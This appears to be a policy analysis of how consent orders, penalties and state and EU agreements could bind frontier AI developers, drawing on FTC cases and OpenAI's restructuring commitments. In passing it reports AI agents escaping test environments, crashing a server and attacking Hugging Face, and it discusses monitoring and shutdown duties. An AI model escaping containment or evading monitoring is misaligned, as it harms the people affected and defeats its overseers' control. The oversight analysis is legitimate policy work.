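| Google, 2011 FTC order | No misrepresenting users' control over data collection | Allegedly placed cookies that it had said Safari would block | Up to 10 months | $22.5 million, August 2012; settled, breach denied |
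| Facebook, 2012 FTC order | No misrepresenting users' control over their information; keep a privacy program | Allegedly let apps collect data about users' friends after removing a notice | More than six years | $5 billion and a stricter order, July 2019; settled without admission |
| Twitter, 2011 FTC order | No misrepresenting how it protected users' information | Allegedly used security phone numbers and emails for advertising | Nine years | $150 million and a stricter order, May 2022; settled without admission |
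| Apple, 2021 injunction after trial | No prohibiting links to other ways to pay | Charged a 27 percent commission and restricted the links | 15 months | Contempt and detailed new restrictions, April 2025; upheld in part, now before the Supreme Court |

### Which sanctions worked

If the government's allegations were right, Google, Facebook and Twitter did what their orders plainly forbade. The penalties came too late to stop that conduct. Twitter had stopped using the security information for ads more than two years before it paid, Facebook had closed off most of the friends' data by 2015, and Google stopped after Mayer exposed what it was doing. For Facebook and Twitter, the main lasting result was a stricter order. Facebook's now includes tougher assessments.

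Apple, by contrast, followed some of the injunction's words while defeating their purpose. An ordinary fine would probably not have changed that, since Apple had designed its plan to protect a very large stream of revenue, but specific instructions from the judge did. Within days of the April 2025 ruling, Apple changed its rules for American apps, and Spotify added links from its app to its website. But the effect was incomplete. Epic Games later told the Ninth Circuit in a filing that most developers were still holding back because of uncertainty over the appeals. Epic has an interest in saying so, but a developer might reasonably avoid rebuilding its payment system around a ruling that the Supreme Court could reverse.

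When a company honestly disputes what an order means, the court should clarify the order rather than punish the company. In Microsoft's browser case, for example, the judge found the decree too ambiguous to support a contempt finding. Such disputes would be common under an AI order, since engineers can sincerely disagree about whether an automated system is "monitoring" an agent if it checks only a sample of the agent's actions. If a wrong guess brought heavy penalties, developers might avoid useful safety tests that they feared might violate the order.

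Honest disagreement about what an order requires and deliberate evasion can look the same from outside. In Apple's case, internal records made it possible to tell them apart. Apple told the court that it had relied on a consultant's report dated January 2024 to set its commission, but the records showed that it had chosen the commission in July 2023. An AI order should therefore require the developer to keep records of how it decided to comply, including any options it rejected.

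### What the penalties add up to

The maximum depends mostly on how a court counts violations, as it does with California's ordinary penalties. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law faces a separate penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation also counts separately. The table applies both rates to some possible counts. Two of these counts come from OpenAI's reported incidents in 2026, when no such order covered its testing.

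| What the court counts | Violations | FTC maximum | California maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day for a year | 365 | $19.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California | About 80 | $4.2 million | $480,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $37 million | $4.2 million |
| Each of a million users who saw a false statement | 1,000,000 | $53 billion | $6 billion |

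Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. At that rate, it would take in $19.4 million in about two and a half hours. The $53 billion figure is more than three times its revenue for the quarter.

Courts have accepted very large counts of violations. Reader's Digest agreed to an FTC order that barred it from mailing imitation checks, then mailed "travel checks" and "cash-convertible bonds" to promote its sweepstakes. A judge found these just as likely to deceive people and counted each letter as a violation, for a total of 17,940,521. But he set the penalty at $1.75 million, or about 10 cents a letter, according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*. At $5,000 a letter, the maximum before Congress raised it in 1973, the total would have been about $90 billion.

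Counting violations by day produces smaller totals, and judges reduce those too. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes a case in which the defendants knowingly violated an FTC order for 784 days. The maximum penalty was $12.5 million, and the court awarded $3.5 million.

Counting violations by user makes sense for a false statement that reached a large audience, but not for a failure to isolate a test environment or monitor an agent, because no user is involved. A court would probably count these failures, which matter most for safety, by the day, the test or the agent, so the maximum penalty would be in the millions. A developer could therefore face a much larger penalty for making false claims about its containment than for failing to contain its systems.

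The order's wording can correct some of this. The number of violations depends partly on the order's language, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in *United States v. Reader's Digest Ass'n, Inc.* (1980). An order could say that each hour that each agent runs without monitoring is a separate violation. If 700 agents ran unmonitored for 60 hours, there would be 42,000 violations and a maximum FTC penalty of about $2.2 billion. A judge might still award much less, but the developer could not assume so when deciding whether to go ahead with a test.

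### When a penalty would come too late

A penalty deters a company if the company expects to lose more from a breach than it gains, and that is hard to achieve in frontier AI. If skipping a safeguard brought a release forward by a month, the developer would risk daily FTC penalties totaling about $1.6 million. Anthropic's monthly revenue is more than $5 billion. Only part of that would depend on any one release, but even 1 percent is more than $50 million. The developer would also discount the penalty for the chance that nobody discovers the breach.

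Higher penalties would help deter ordinary breaches, but no penalty can match a harm larger than the company's total worth. A developer that caused a catastrophe would be bankrupt whether the court fined it $10 billion or $10 trillion, so the larger fine adds no deterrence. Executives may also believe that the catastrophe will not happen. For such harms, an order has to work mainly by stopping the dangerous activity beforehand.

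A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, before hearing from the company. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but can last until the case ends. In 1973, Congress gave the FTC the power to seek both, as Villafranco and deLorimier note. Section 5(l) separately lets a judge issue an injunction to enforce an existing FTC order.

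A consent decree is quicker to enforce, because the government returns to a judge who already knows the company. In Microsoft's browser dispute, the settlement came five weeks after the second request for contempt. If a company still refuses to obey, the judge can impose a daily fine that grows until it does, or jail the responsible executives until they comply. Judges very rarely jail executives of large companies, but the threat would matter more to a wealthy founder than a fine that the company pays.

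Even a fast court can act only after someone reports a problem. No court could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because by OpenAI's account the company learned of it only afterwards. An order could have made a difference only through duties that applied before the attack, such as a requirement that a test shut down automatically whenever monitoring fails. A judge could then act against a developer that disabled the shutdown, ideally before it ran the next test.

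Appeals can cause longer delays than the trial judge does. The 2021 injunction against Apple had no effect for more than two years because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the first appeal. The April 2025 ban on commissions took effect at once. The Supreme Court's docket shows that Justice Elena Kagan refused in August 2026 to halt the trial court proceedings, even though the Court had agreed to hear Apple's case. A settlement avoids most of this delay because the developer gives up its right to appeal the order.

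## How orders are changed, shortened or withdrawn

A company that finds its order too costly can ask the judge or agency that issued it to loosen or end it. This is usually much cheaper than violating the order. The government can also act on its own. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against an AI company that had not petitioned for relief.

### The legal tests

The leading case on court decrees is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979, officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with a separate cell for each person awaiting trial. The number of inmates then grew faster than they had projected, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some of the cells. The lower courts refused, because a 1932 Supreme Court decision required a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. The Supreme Court adopted an easier test. The party that wants a change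 must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the new terms must suit that change. *Rufo* was about a public institution, but several appeals courts have since applied its test to commercial decrees.

The Court added that a party ordinarily cannot rely on events it actually anticipated when it signed. In an AI case, this rule would constrain both sides. A developer that signed an order in 2026 could hardly claim later that it had not anticipated rapid progress. A government that wanted stricter terms because models had become more dangerous would face the same objection. The parties would do better to specify in the order what happens when capabilities increase.

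State courts have their own tests, and a California judge can change an injunction if the facts or law have materially changed, or if doing so would serve "the ends of justice". That last ground would give OpenAI a little more scope to seek changes if California's suit ended in an order.

Under section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC may change or set aside its own administrative orders if changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require it. The public interest ground is very loosely defined. In its Rytr decision, *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC described its discretion as broad and relied on a 1967 ruling that reopening an order requires no stronger public interest than issuing it did.

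A company under an order can petition the Commission at any time to change or withdraw the order, and the FTC Act gives the Commission 120 days to decide. If the Commission starts the process itself, it has to tell the company what it wants to change and why, and give the company 30 days to answer.

Outsiders can comment on a company's petition, but they cannot file one. Scott Sheffield, the founder of the oil company Pioneer, tried in 2025. Exxon Mobil had bought Pioneer, and an FTC order barred Exxon from putting him on its board. The FTC denied his petition for lack of standing, even though the order restricted him by name. It then set the order aside on its own initiative, with Exxon's consent, because it found that the complaint had not alleged any antitrust violation.

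The FTC Act lets only the company under an order ask an appeals court to review it, so a safety group that thought the Commission had released a developer too easily would probably be unable to appeal. With a court decree, the group could at least ask the judge for permission to intervene or file a brief, though the judge might still disagree. In 2020, a federal judge granted the Justice Department's request to end the Paramount decrees, which had restricted how Hollywood studios dealt with theaters since the 1940s. Independent theater owners objected and lost, but the judge had to consider their objections and give reasons.

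### How the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

Rytr sells a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted consumer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this tool was unfair and gave users the means to deceive shoppers. According to the complaint, the tool produced reviews with details unrelated to what the user had typed, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the final order banned the company from selling any review-writing service for 20 years.

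The Commission's two Republicans dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the majority's theory would apply equally to anyone who makes pencils or printers. Holyoak, the other dissenter, had complained in an earlier case that the FTC advanced one of its novel theories only in consent orders, where no court would examine it. This is a fair criticism of consent orders in general, and it applies to many of the legal theories a government might use against a frontier developer.

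Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of all FTC orders and for changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in an analysis that week that it was highly unusual for a White House plan to include actions for independent agencies, and named the Rytr settlement as a possible candidate for review.

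The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, by a 2-0 vote of its only sitting commissioners, both Republicans. Because Rytr consented, the FTC skipped the notice and the 30 days for an answer. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, wrote that the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a few times in 25 years, nearly always to modify the order.

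The FTC gave two reasons. The first was that the complaint did not describe a violation of the law. It did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew or should have known of users who meant to deceive people. It also gave no adequate basis for finding that the tool was likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

The FTC's second reason was that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, but it derived this almost entirely from the first. It reasoned that an order not based on a violation protects nobody, so any burden the order imposes is undue. The FTC did not estimate what the ban had cost Rytr or anyone else.

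### Which reason would threaten a safety order

A finding that the complaint was defective would end a whole order at once. The danger is greatest for orders based on new theories, such as the theory that a developer acted unfairly by creating a small risk of catastrophe. A later Commission could adopt the reasoning in *Rytr* almost word for word, since the complaint would again be about harm that had not happened yet.

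An order based on deception would be much safer from withdrawal. In the Rytr decision, the FTC said that companies should answer for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do, and it cited as an example its order against DoNotPay, which advertised an AI lawyer. A complaint alleging that a developer lied about its containment, with logs to prove it, would fit that policy. It would also help if the developer admitted the main facts, because a later Commission would then find it awkward to call the case baseless. But companies settle partly to avoid admitting anything.

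The burden on innovation is a more serious threat to individual terms. If the complaint is sound, the FTC has to weigh the need for a change against the need to keep the order as it is. A ban on false safety claims puts almost no burden on an honest developer, so it should survive. Outside testing before every release takes time and money, and a duty to stop a test when monitoring fails could delay a model. A Commission that wanted to help AI companies could remove those fencing-in terms, keep the ban, and truthfully say that the order was still in force. *Rytr* does not show how the FTC would weigh these needs, because the FTC found no need to keep that order.

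### X's petition

In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), filed on May 15, X Corp. asks the FTC to set aside the 2022 order that followed Twitter's use of phone numbers collected for security to advertise. Failing that, X wants the order to end no later than December 31, 2026, before it has to prepare for another outside assessment.

X argues that the company that signed the order no longer exists. Elon Musk took over in October 2022, and X says that everyone responsible for the failures has left. It cites a decision in which the FTC released the successors of National Comics, by then DC Comics, from an old order. But the chief privacy officer and the chief information security officer also left, resigning within two weeks of the takeover, and a footnote in the petition quotes testimony that the whole internal audit team had gone. Such turnover is at least as good a reason to keep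 monitoring a company as to stop. Three senators argued in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey that Musk knew, or should have known, what he was buying, because the order was five months old when he bought Twitter.

X also says that the order has served its purpose and now only costs money. Its assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. X puts the cost of the order at nearly $17 million since 2022, and by the middle of 2023 it had answered more than 200 demands for information and documents. Answering them was no doubt inconvenient, but the order's average annual cost over four years is less than 0.1 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

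X's best legal argument comes from a private lawsuit, *Yeh v. Twitter*. In January 2026 a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed that the company used contact details for advertising. The ruling may weaken the FTC's case, but it does not necessarily refute it, as X says, because the FTC was not a party to the lawsuit and applies a different law. In a deception case, the FTC would ask what people understood when Twitter requested a phone number to secure their accounts, and a sentence elsewhere in a long policy does not necessarily correct a misleading request. California's Supreme Court has since agreed to review the decision, on a question about who may sue.

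People who dislike Musk may give the complaints about free speech less attention than they deserve. In December 2022, FTC staff used the order to demand the names of all journalists to whom X had given access to its internal files. The demand may have been innocent, because the files might have contained private user data, which the order protects. But a partner at EY, the assessor at the time, later testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the result of the assessment before it had started. An AI order would give officials similar powers over companies whose products answer millions of political questions, so it should limit officials' demands to subjects such as testing, security and incidents.

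Finally, X argues that the order holds back American AI because X belongs to the same group of companies as xAI, and X's engineers spend time on assessments that they could spend on AI. This is the weakest argument, since the order does not cover xAI's models. It is also potentially the most damaging, because if the FTC accepted it, almost any order against a company connected to an AI developer would count as a burden on AI innovation.

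The FTC (2026) took public comments until July 2. Twelve states led by Iowa supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) opposed the petition and warned that granting it would look like another "politically motivated pardon". A coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also objected.

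No decision was public by early December, although the FTC Act's 120-day deadline had passed in September. If X wins on the basis of *Yeh*, the decision would help only X, but a ruling that new management or work on AI is sufficient grounds for relief would help nearly every frontier developer that might come under an order.

### How long an order should last

Whatever happens to X, the FTC may shorten its orders generally. Ferguson's review compares the 20-year default with other agencies' practice, and he told MLex (2026) that 20 years is "not in step" with the rest of the government. He might shorten the default or drop it, because he thinks an order's length should depend on the violation and the risk that the company will repeat it. There is no timetable. MLex reports that Congress has also expressed concern about the policy, but the FTC set the default itself and could change it without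 new legislation.

*Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Terrell, 2026) summarizes a comment to the FTC in which the law firm Kelley Drye, where Villafranco practices, used X's case to argue for a default of ten years, with earlier end dates for some provisions. The firm warns that safeguards can become outdated, a risk that is greatest in AI, and objects that companies keep paying for audits and reports long after they have shown that they comply. It also notes that the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau typically impose shorter terms.

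The best argument for long orders is that violations take years to surface. Twitter's misuse of phone numbers began in 2013, two years into its first order, and became public in 2019. If that order had lasted only five years, more than half of the misuse would have fallen outside it. A five-year term would also have ended Facebook's 2012 order in 2017, months before the public learned about Cambridge Analytica. A ten-year term would have covered both discoveries. These cases are therefore strong evidence against five-year orders but weaker evidence for 20-year ones, especially if a new violation restarts the term, as it does now.

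For a frontier developer, the difference between a 10-year and a 20-year order may not matter much. If the most dangerous models arrive within the next several years, whether the order stays in force after the next change of administration matters more than whether it lasts until 2046.

### The attempt to tighten Meta's order

The FTC can also seek to make an order stricter. In May 2023 it proposed expanding Meta's 2020 privacy order, partly because it said Meta had misled parents about their control over whom their children could talk to in a messaging app. The changes would hold back new products until an assessor approved the privacy program, stop Meta from making money from minors' data, and restrict its use of facial recognition.

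Meta had not agreed to the changes and fought them in several places at once. It told the FTC that section 5(b) does not let the agency change a consent order without the company's agreement, and that the agency was really punishing alleged violations, for which it should have gone to court. The FTC (2024) concluded that it had this power, subject to the courts' decisions.

Meta also sued, arguing that the FTC violates due process by acting as both prosecutor and judge. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the proceeding while he considered that claim. He reasoned that if the FTC was right about the danger to consumers' privacy, the public interest favored letting the proceeding continue (Fortune, 2024).

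The longest dispute is over whether the court or the FTC controls the order. In 2020 a federal judge, Timothy Kelly, approved the court settlement, with the FTC's administrative order attached. Kelly ruled in 2023 that the attachment was not part of his decree, so he could not stop the FTC from changing it. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025 because of a provision in the settlement (MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025)). Meta then renewed its request. The government answered in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the statute allowed the FTC to modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). Meta was still arguing in November that only the court had jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). No ruling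 had surfaced by early December, and the FTC had not imposed the stricter terms, three and a half years after it proposed them.

A government that expects to need stricter terms for a frontier developer should get the company to accept them in the original order, to take effect on a clear trigger, such as a model escaping its test environment. The developer could still dispute whether the trigger had occurred, but not that it had agreed to the stricter terms.

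If Meta wins, some orders could also become harder to loosen, because an FTC that needs a judge's permission to tighten an order would probably need it to relax one. X's 2022 order also accompanied a court settlement, so if that settlement contains similar wording, two commissioners might not be able to release X without a judge's permission.

### Presidential control of the FTC

Until recently, a president who wanted the FTC to drop an order had to persuade commissioners he could not easily replace. A 1914 law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without giving any of those reasons. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered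 independent* (2026).

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners is unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld that limit (Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026)). The FTC had set aside the Rytr order six months earlier, so the ruling did not cause that decision. But the president can now immediately fire a commissioner who refuses to release a favored company from its order.

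A president who wanted stricter AI oversight could use the same control, and might direct the FTC to press its current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. But withdrawing an order is easier than restoring it. One Commission can quickly set an order aside if the company consents, as Rytr did. The next Commission would have to file a new complaint and then either win the case or persuade the company to settle again.

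The loss of minority commissioners also matters because their dissents can supply reasoning for a later majority. Ferguson's 2024 dissent supplied most of the reasoning the FTC adopted when he was chairman, but in December 2025 no Democrat was left to write a similar dissent.

Bipartisan orders may last longer. The 2022 order against Twitter was unanimous, and the senators note in their letter that its two Republican supporters called it an "excellent settlement". That makes it harder to dismiss as one party's project than the Rytr order, which passed 3-2. The outcome of X's petition will show how much this difference matters. The think tank TechFreedom has asked the FTC to write a general rule for consent decrees before it rules on X, so that they stay stable when the leadership changes. A rule would make sudden reversals more embarrassing, although a later Commission could repeal it.

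### Who has to agree

The forms of order differ widely in how many people can block a change. The table assumes that the company wants looser terms.

| Form | Who else must agree | Who can stop enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| FTC administrative order | A majority of the sitting commissioners, whom the president can remove | The FTC and the Justice Department, both under the president |
| Federal consent decree | The judge, and normally the agency that brought the case | That agency |
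| Judgment obtained by one state | A state judge, and normally the attorney general | That attorney general |
| Multistate judgment | The judge, and normally every state that signed, unless the judgment sets another rule | Only all of the states together |

The qualifier "normally" is needed because a judge can loosen a decree over the government's objection if the company passes the test in *Rufo*. When the government and the company agree on a change, a judge will usually approve it. The judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than readers may infer from the table, but is still independent, since neither the president nor the company can remove a judge.

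Judges can do little when an agency leaves an order in place but ignores violations. They rarely start contempt proceedings on their own, and an administrative order has no judge who could start them. Non-enforcement may be the most likely way for a safety order to fail, because it requires no petition, public comment or published reasons.

A multistate judgment is the best protection against that. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that 29 states joined Meta's settlement over harm to teenagers. If one attorney general loses interest or leaves office, another can usually still go to the judge. The states now suing OpenAI have sued separately, over different conduct. If they also settled separately, each order would depend on one attorney general's office.

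Congress could still weaken all of the state orders at once by preempting state AI laws. In *Rufo*, the Supreme Court said that a judge may modify a decree when a change in the law makes legal what the decree was meant to prevent, and must do so when federal law prohibits something the decree requires. Every developer under a state judgment would therefore have a reason to go back to court, though with less chance of success if the judgment was based on false statements.

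## Safety agreements regulators have already made with AI developers

Some regulators have obtained binding safety promises from AI developers without a consent order. OpenAI made the most extensive of these promises in October 2025, when it wanted California and Delaware to let it restructure. In Europe, a regulator can accept promises that a company offers during an investigation, make them binding by its own decision, and fine the company for breaking them.

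### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled a business. In December 2024 it proposed to free the business from that control and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the plan. Both objected. In the restructuring OpenAI carried out in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the business's directors.

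In a memorandum of understanding signed on October 27, the California Department of Justice (2025) agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI. The most unusual one requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

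Taken literally, this is a stronger duty than any in the developers' safety frameworks. If a safeguard would cost a billion dollars and delay a model by six months, the directors are not allowed to count the loss to investors against it. But the duty applies to the directors' reasons, and they can describe almost any commercial decision in terms of the mission. A director who wanted to release a model early could argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. To prove a breach, the state would need emails or testimony showing that money was the real reason.

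The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has more concrete powers. It oversees how the company develops and deploys its models, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and to send the contract to the attorney general. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

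Other terms are meant to keep the directors independent. A majority of the company's directors must come from outside management and have no interest that could compromise their judgment, although the board itself decides who meets that test. OpenAI also had one year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its rights as a shareholder, or a headquarters move out of California. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. These notice terms don't give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is long enough to ask a judge to block a deal. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company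 must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to terminate it. On paper, it lasts longer than a 20-year FTC order. But the nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments in a separate Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for the review, which took more than a year.

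### How the agreement differs from a court decree

Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. No judge approved it, so OpenAI would not be in contempt if it broke a term. The state would have to sue, prove the breach and obtain an order, and OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. Of the four forms of order, the memorandum most resembles an out-of-court assurance, but it lacks New York's rule that breaking an assurance is evidence of breaking the law.

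Unlike a consent decree, the memorandum can also end without a judge's approval. A future California attorney general could release OpenAI by signing a termination, with no hearing or public comment. The separate Delaware agreement provides some protection because a release by California would not cancel it.

The memorandum also names only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company that trains the models is not a party, although many of the terms describe what it will do. California would probably have to enforce those terms through the nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute what happens if the company ignores its parent. A consent decree would normally name both the nonprofit and the company.

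The agreement differs most in its subject matter, because it specifies who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, but not what they must decide. It does not require OpenAI to isolate a test environment, monitor its agents or run any particular evaluation. It provides for no assessor and gives the state no right to inspect logs. One of the few terms about conduct is a promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is even vaguer than the security duty held unenforceable in *LabMD*.

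California also has a source of power that most orders don't provide. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, points out that attorneys general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors. The coalition thinks attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That may be a better remedy than suing over the memorandum, because it targets the people responsible. But it works only because a charity controls OpenAI, so no state could use it to make Google or Meta keep a safety commitment.

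### The first year

The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. Outsiders rarely learn this much about a developer's release decisions. But the committee already had authority over safety before the restructuring, and nobody has published the dates or reasons for the delays, so it is hard to tell whether the agreements affected them.

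The board has changed twice. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI appointed Nubank head David Vélez and BNY head Robin Vince in July 2026. Both joined the nonprofit's board and the company's, so neither appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

OpenAI met the deadline seven weeks early, on September 9, by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally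 verifiable behavior and results".

By that standard, the agreements are difficult to judge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of 20 commitments, signed by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The review appeared before the coalition could take account of Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI's performance as follows:

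| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

These campaigners had every reason to look for violations and did not identify a definite one, which counts in OpenAI's favor. However, they could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. They had to make assumptions about most of the others, because the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public, and neither is what happens at the meetings with the attorneys general.

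They rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three commitments, including the duty to consider only the mission. They argue that the company's decisions before the Hugging Face attack are hard to reconcile with that duty. For example, it resumed its hacking tests three days after agents had crashed an internal server. This looks like poor judgment, but it is weak evidence of a breach because the duty applies to the company's directors and the safety committee. It is not publicly known whether any of them took part in the decision or heard about the crash. If engineers made the decision on their own, it could have been as reckless as the critics allege without breaching the agreement.

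The coalition's second criticism is that the safety committee lacks resources. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is the coalition's most important criticism, because a committee without staff will struggle to question a company with thousands of employees. But the agreement only obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requests, so the company does not break its promise if the nonprofit's directors never ask for a safety staff. Nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board.

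The third is the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The coalition says Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement lets the board decide whether that compromises their independence, so if the state objected, it would be challenging the board's finding.

Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI for leaving its *Preparedness Framework* unchanged since April 2025. The company had said it would review the framework at least once a year and update it before any model reached a critical capability, but it then designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities before writing the update. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework needed new safeguards and said it would add them. The criticism is fair, but the states could not enforce the framework through their agreements, because neither attorney general made following it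 a condition.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, graded the company about a year after the deal. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also objected to directors' outside investments, saying that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in it.

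Some of the website's charges go beyond the memorandum's text. One is that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its description of its mission. But the memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to that statement since the restructuring. Another is that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. It actually requires the company to meet reasonable requests, which is a weaker duty. These mistakes are understandable, because the promises sound stronger in summary than they are in the text. Readers could easily make similar mistakes about a consent order they know only from a press release.

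OpenAI has answered part of the criticism by saying that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. That is the committee's proper role, but the statement does not explain what the committee knew before the attack.

### What the states did after the attack

Both states opened investigations of OpenAI, but neither is publicly known to have accused it of breaking the 2025 agreements.

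The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September, as part of a formal investigation into the attack. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served its own subpoena. It is not clear whether Delaware Attorney General Jennings relied on the Statement of No Objection or on her general powers for the subpoena.

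Two weeks later, California sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. Boone reports that it filed in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum designates for disputes, so the state could easily have added a claim for breach. There are good reasons why it might have preferred not to. The Unfair Competition Law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not. A claim about false statements also depends on what OpenAI said and did, which is easier to prove from records than the directors' motives are. No term in the memorandum deals with test environments. The memorandum did not bar the lawsuit, because both sides had reserved their rights in other litigation.

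The memorandum entitled California to regular meetings with OpenAI's managers, but gave it no right to see the company's incident records. In a complaint, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, even though the state had been entitled to meetings for a year by then. A company can choose what to present in a meeting. An assessor with a right to see the records could have reported the earlier escapes to the state before the attack, provided that OpenAI's staff had recorded them.

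The agreements did have one effect that OpenAI may not have expected. By requiring another independent director, the states helped bring Christiano onto the board, and in his statement on joining he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The states' later complaint quotes the same words from a warning by "current and former employees".

### How Europe can make a developer's promises binding

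The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a procedure much closer to a consent order. The Commission directly supervises developers of general-purpose models, and the Act places its strictest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher.

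A case under Article 93 could go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. Before it requests any corrective measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
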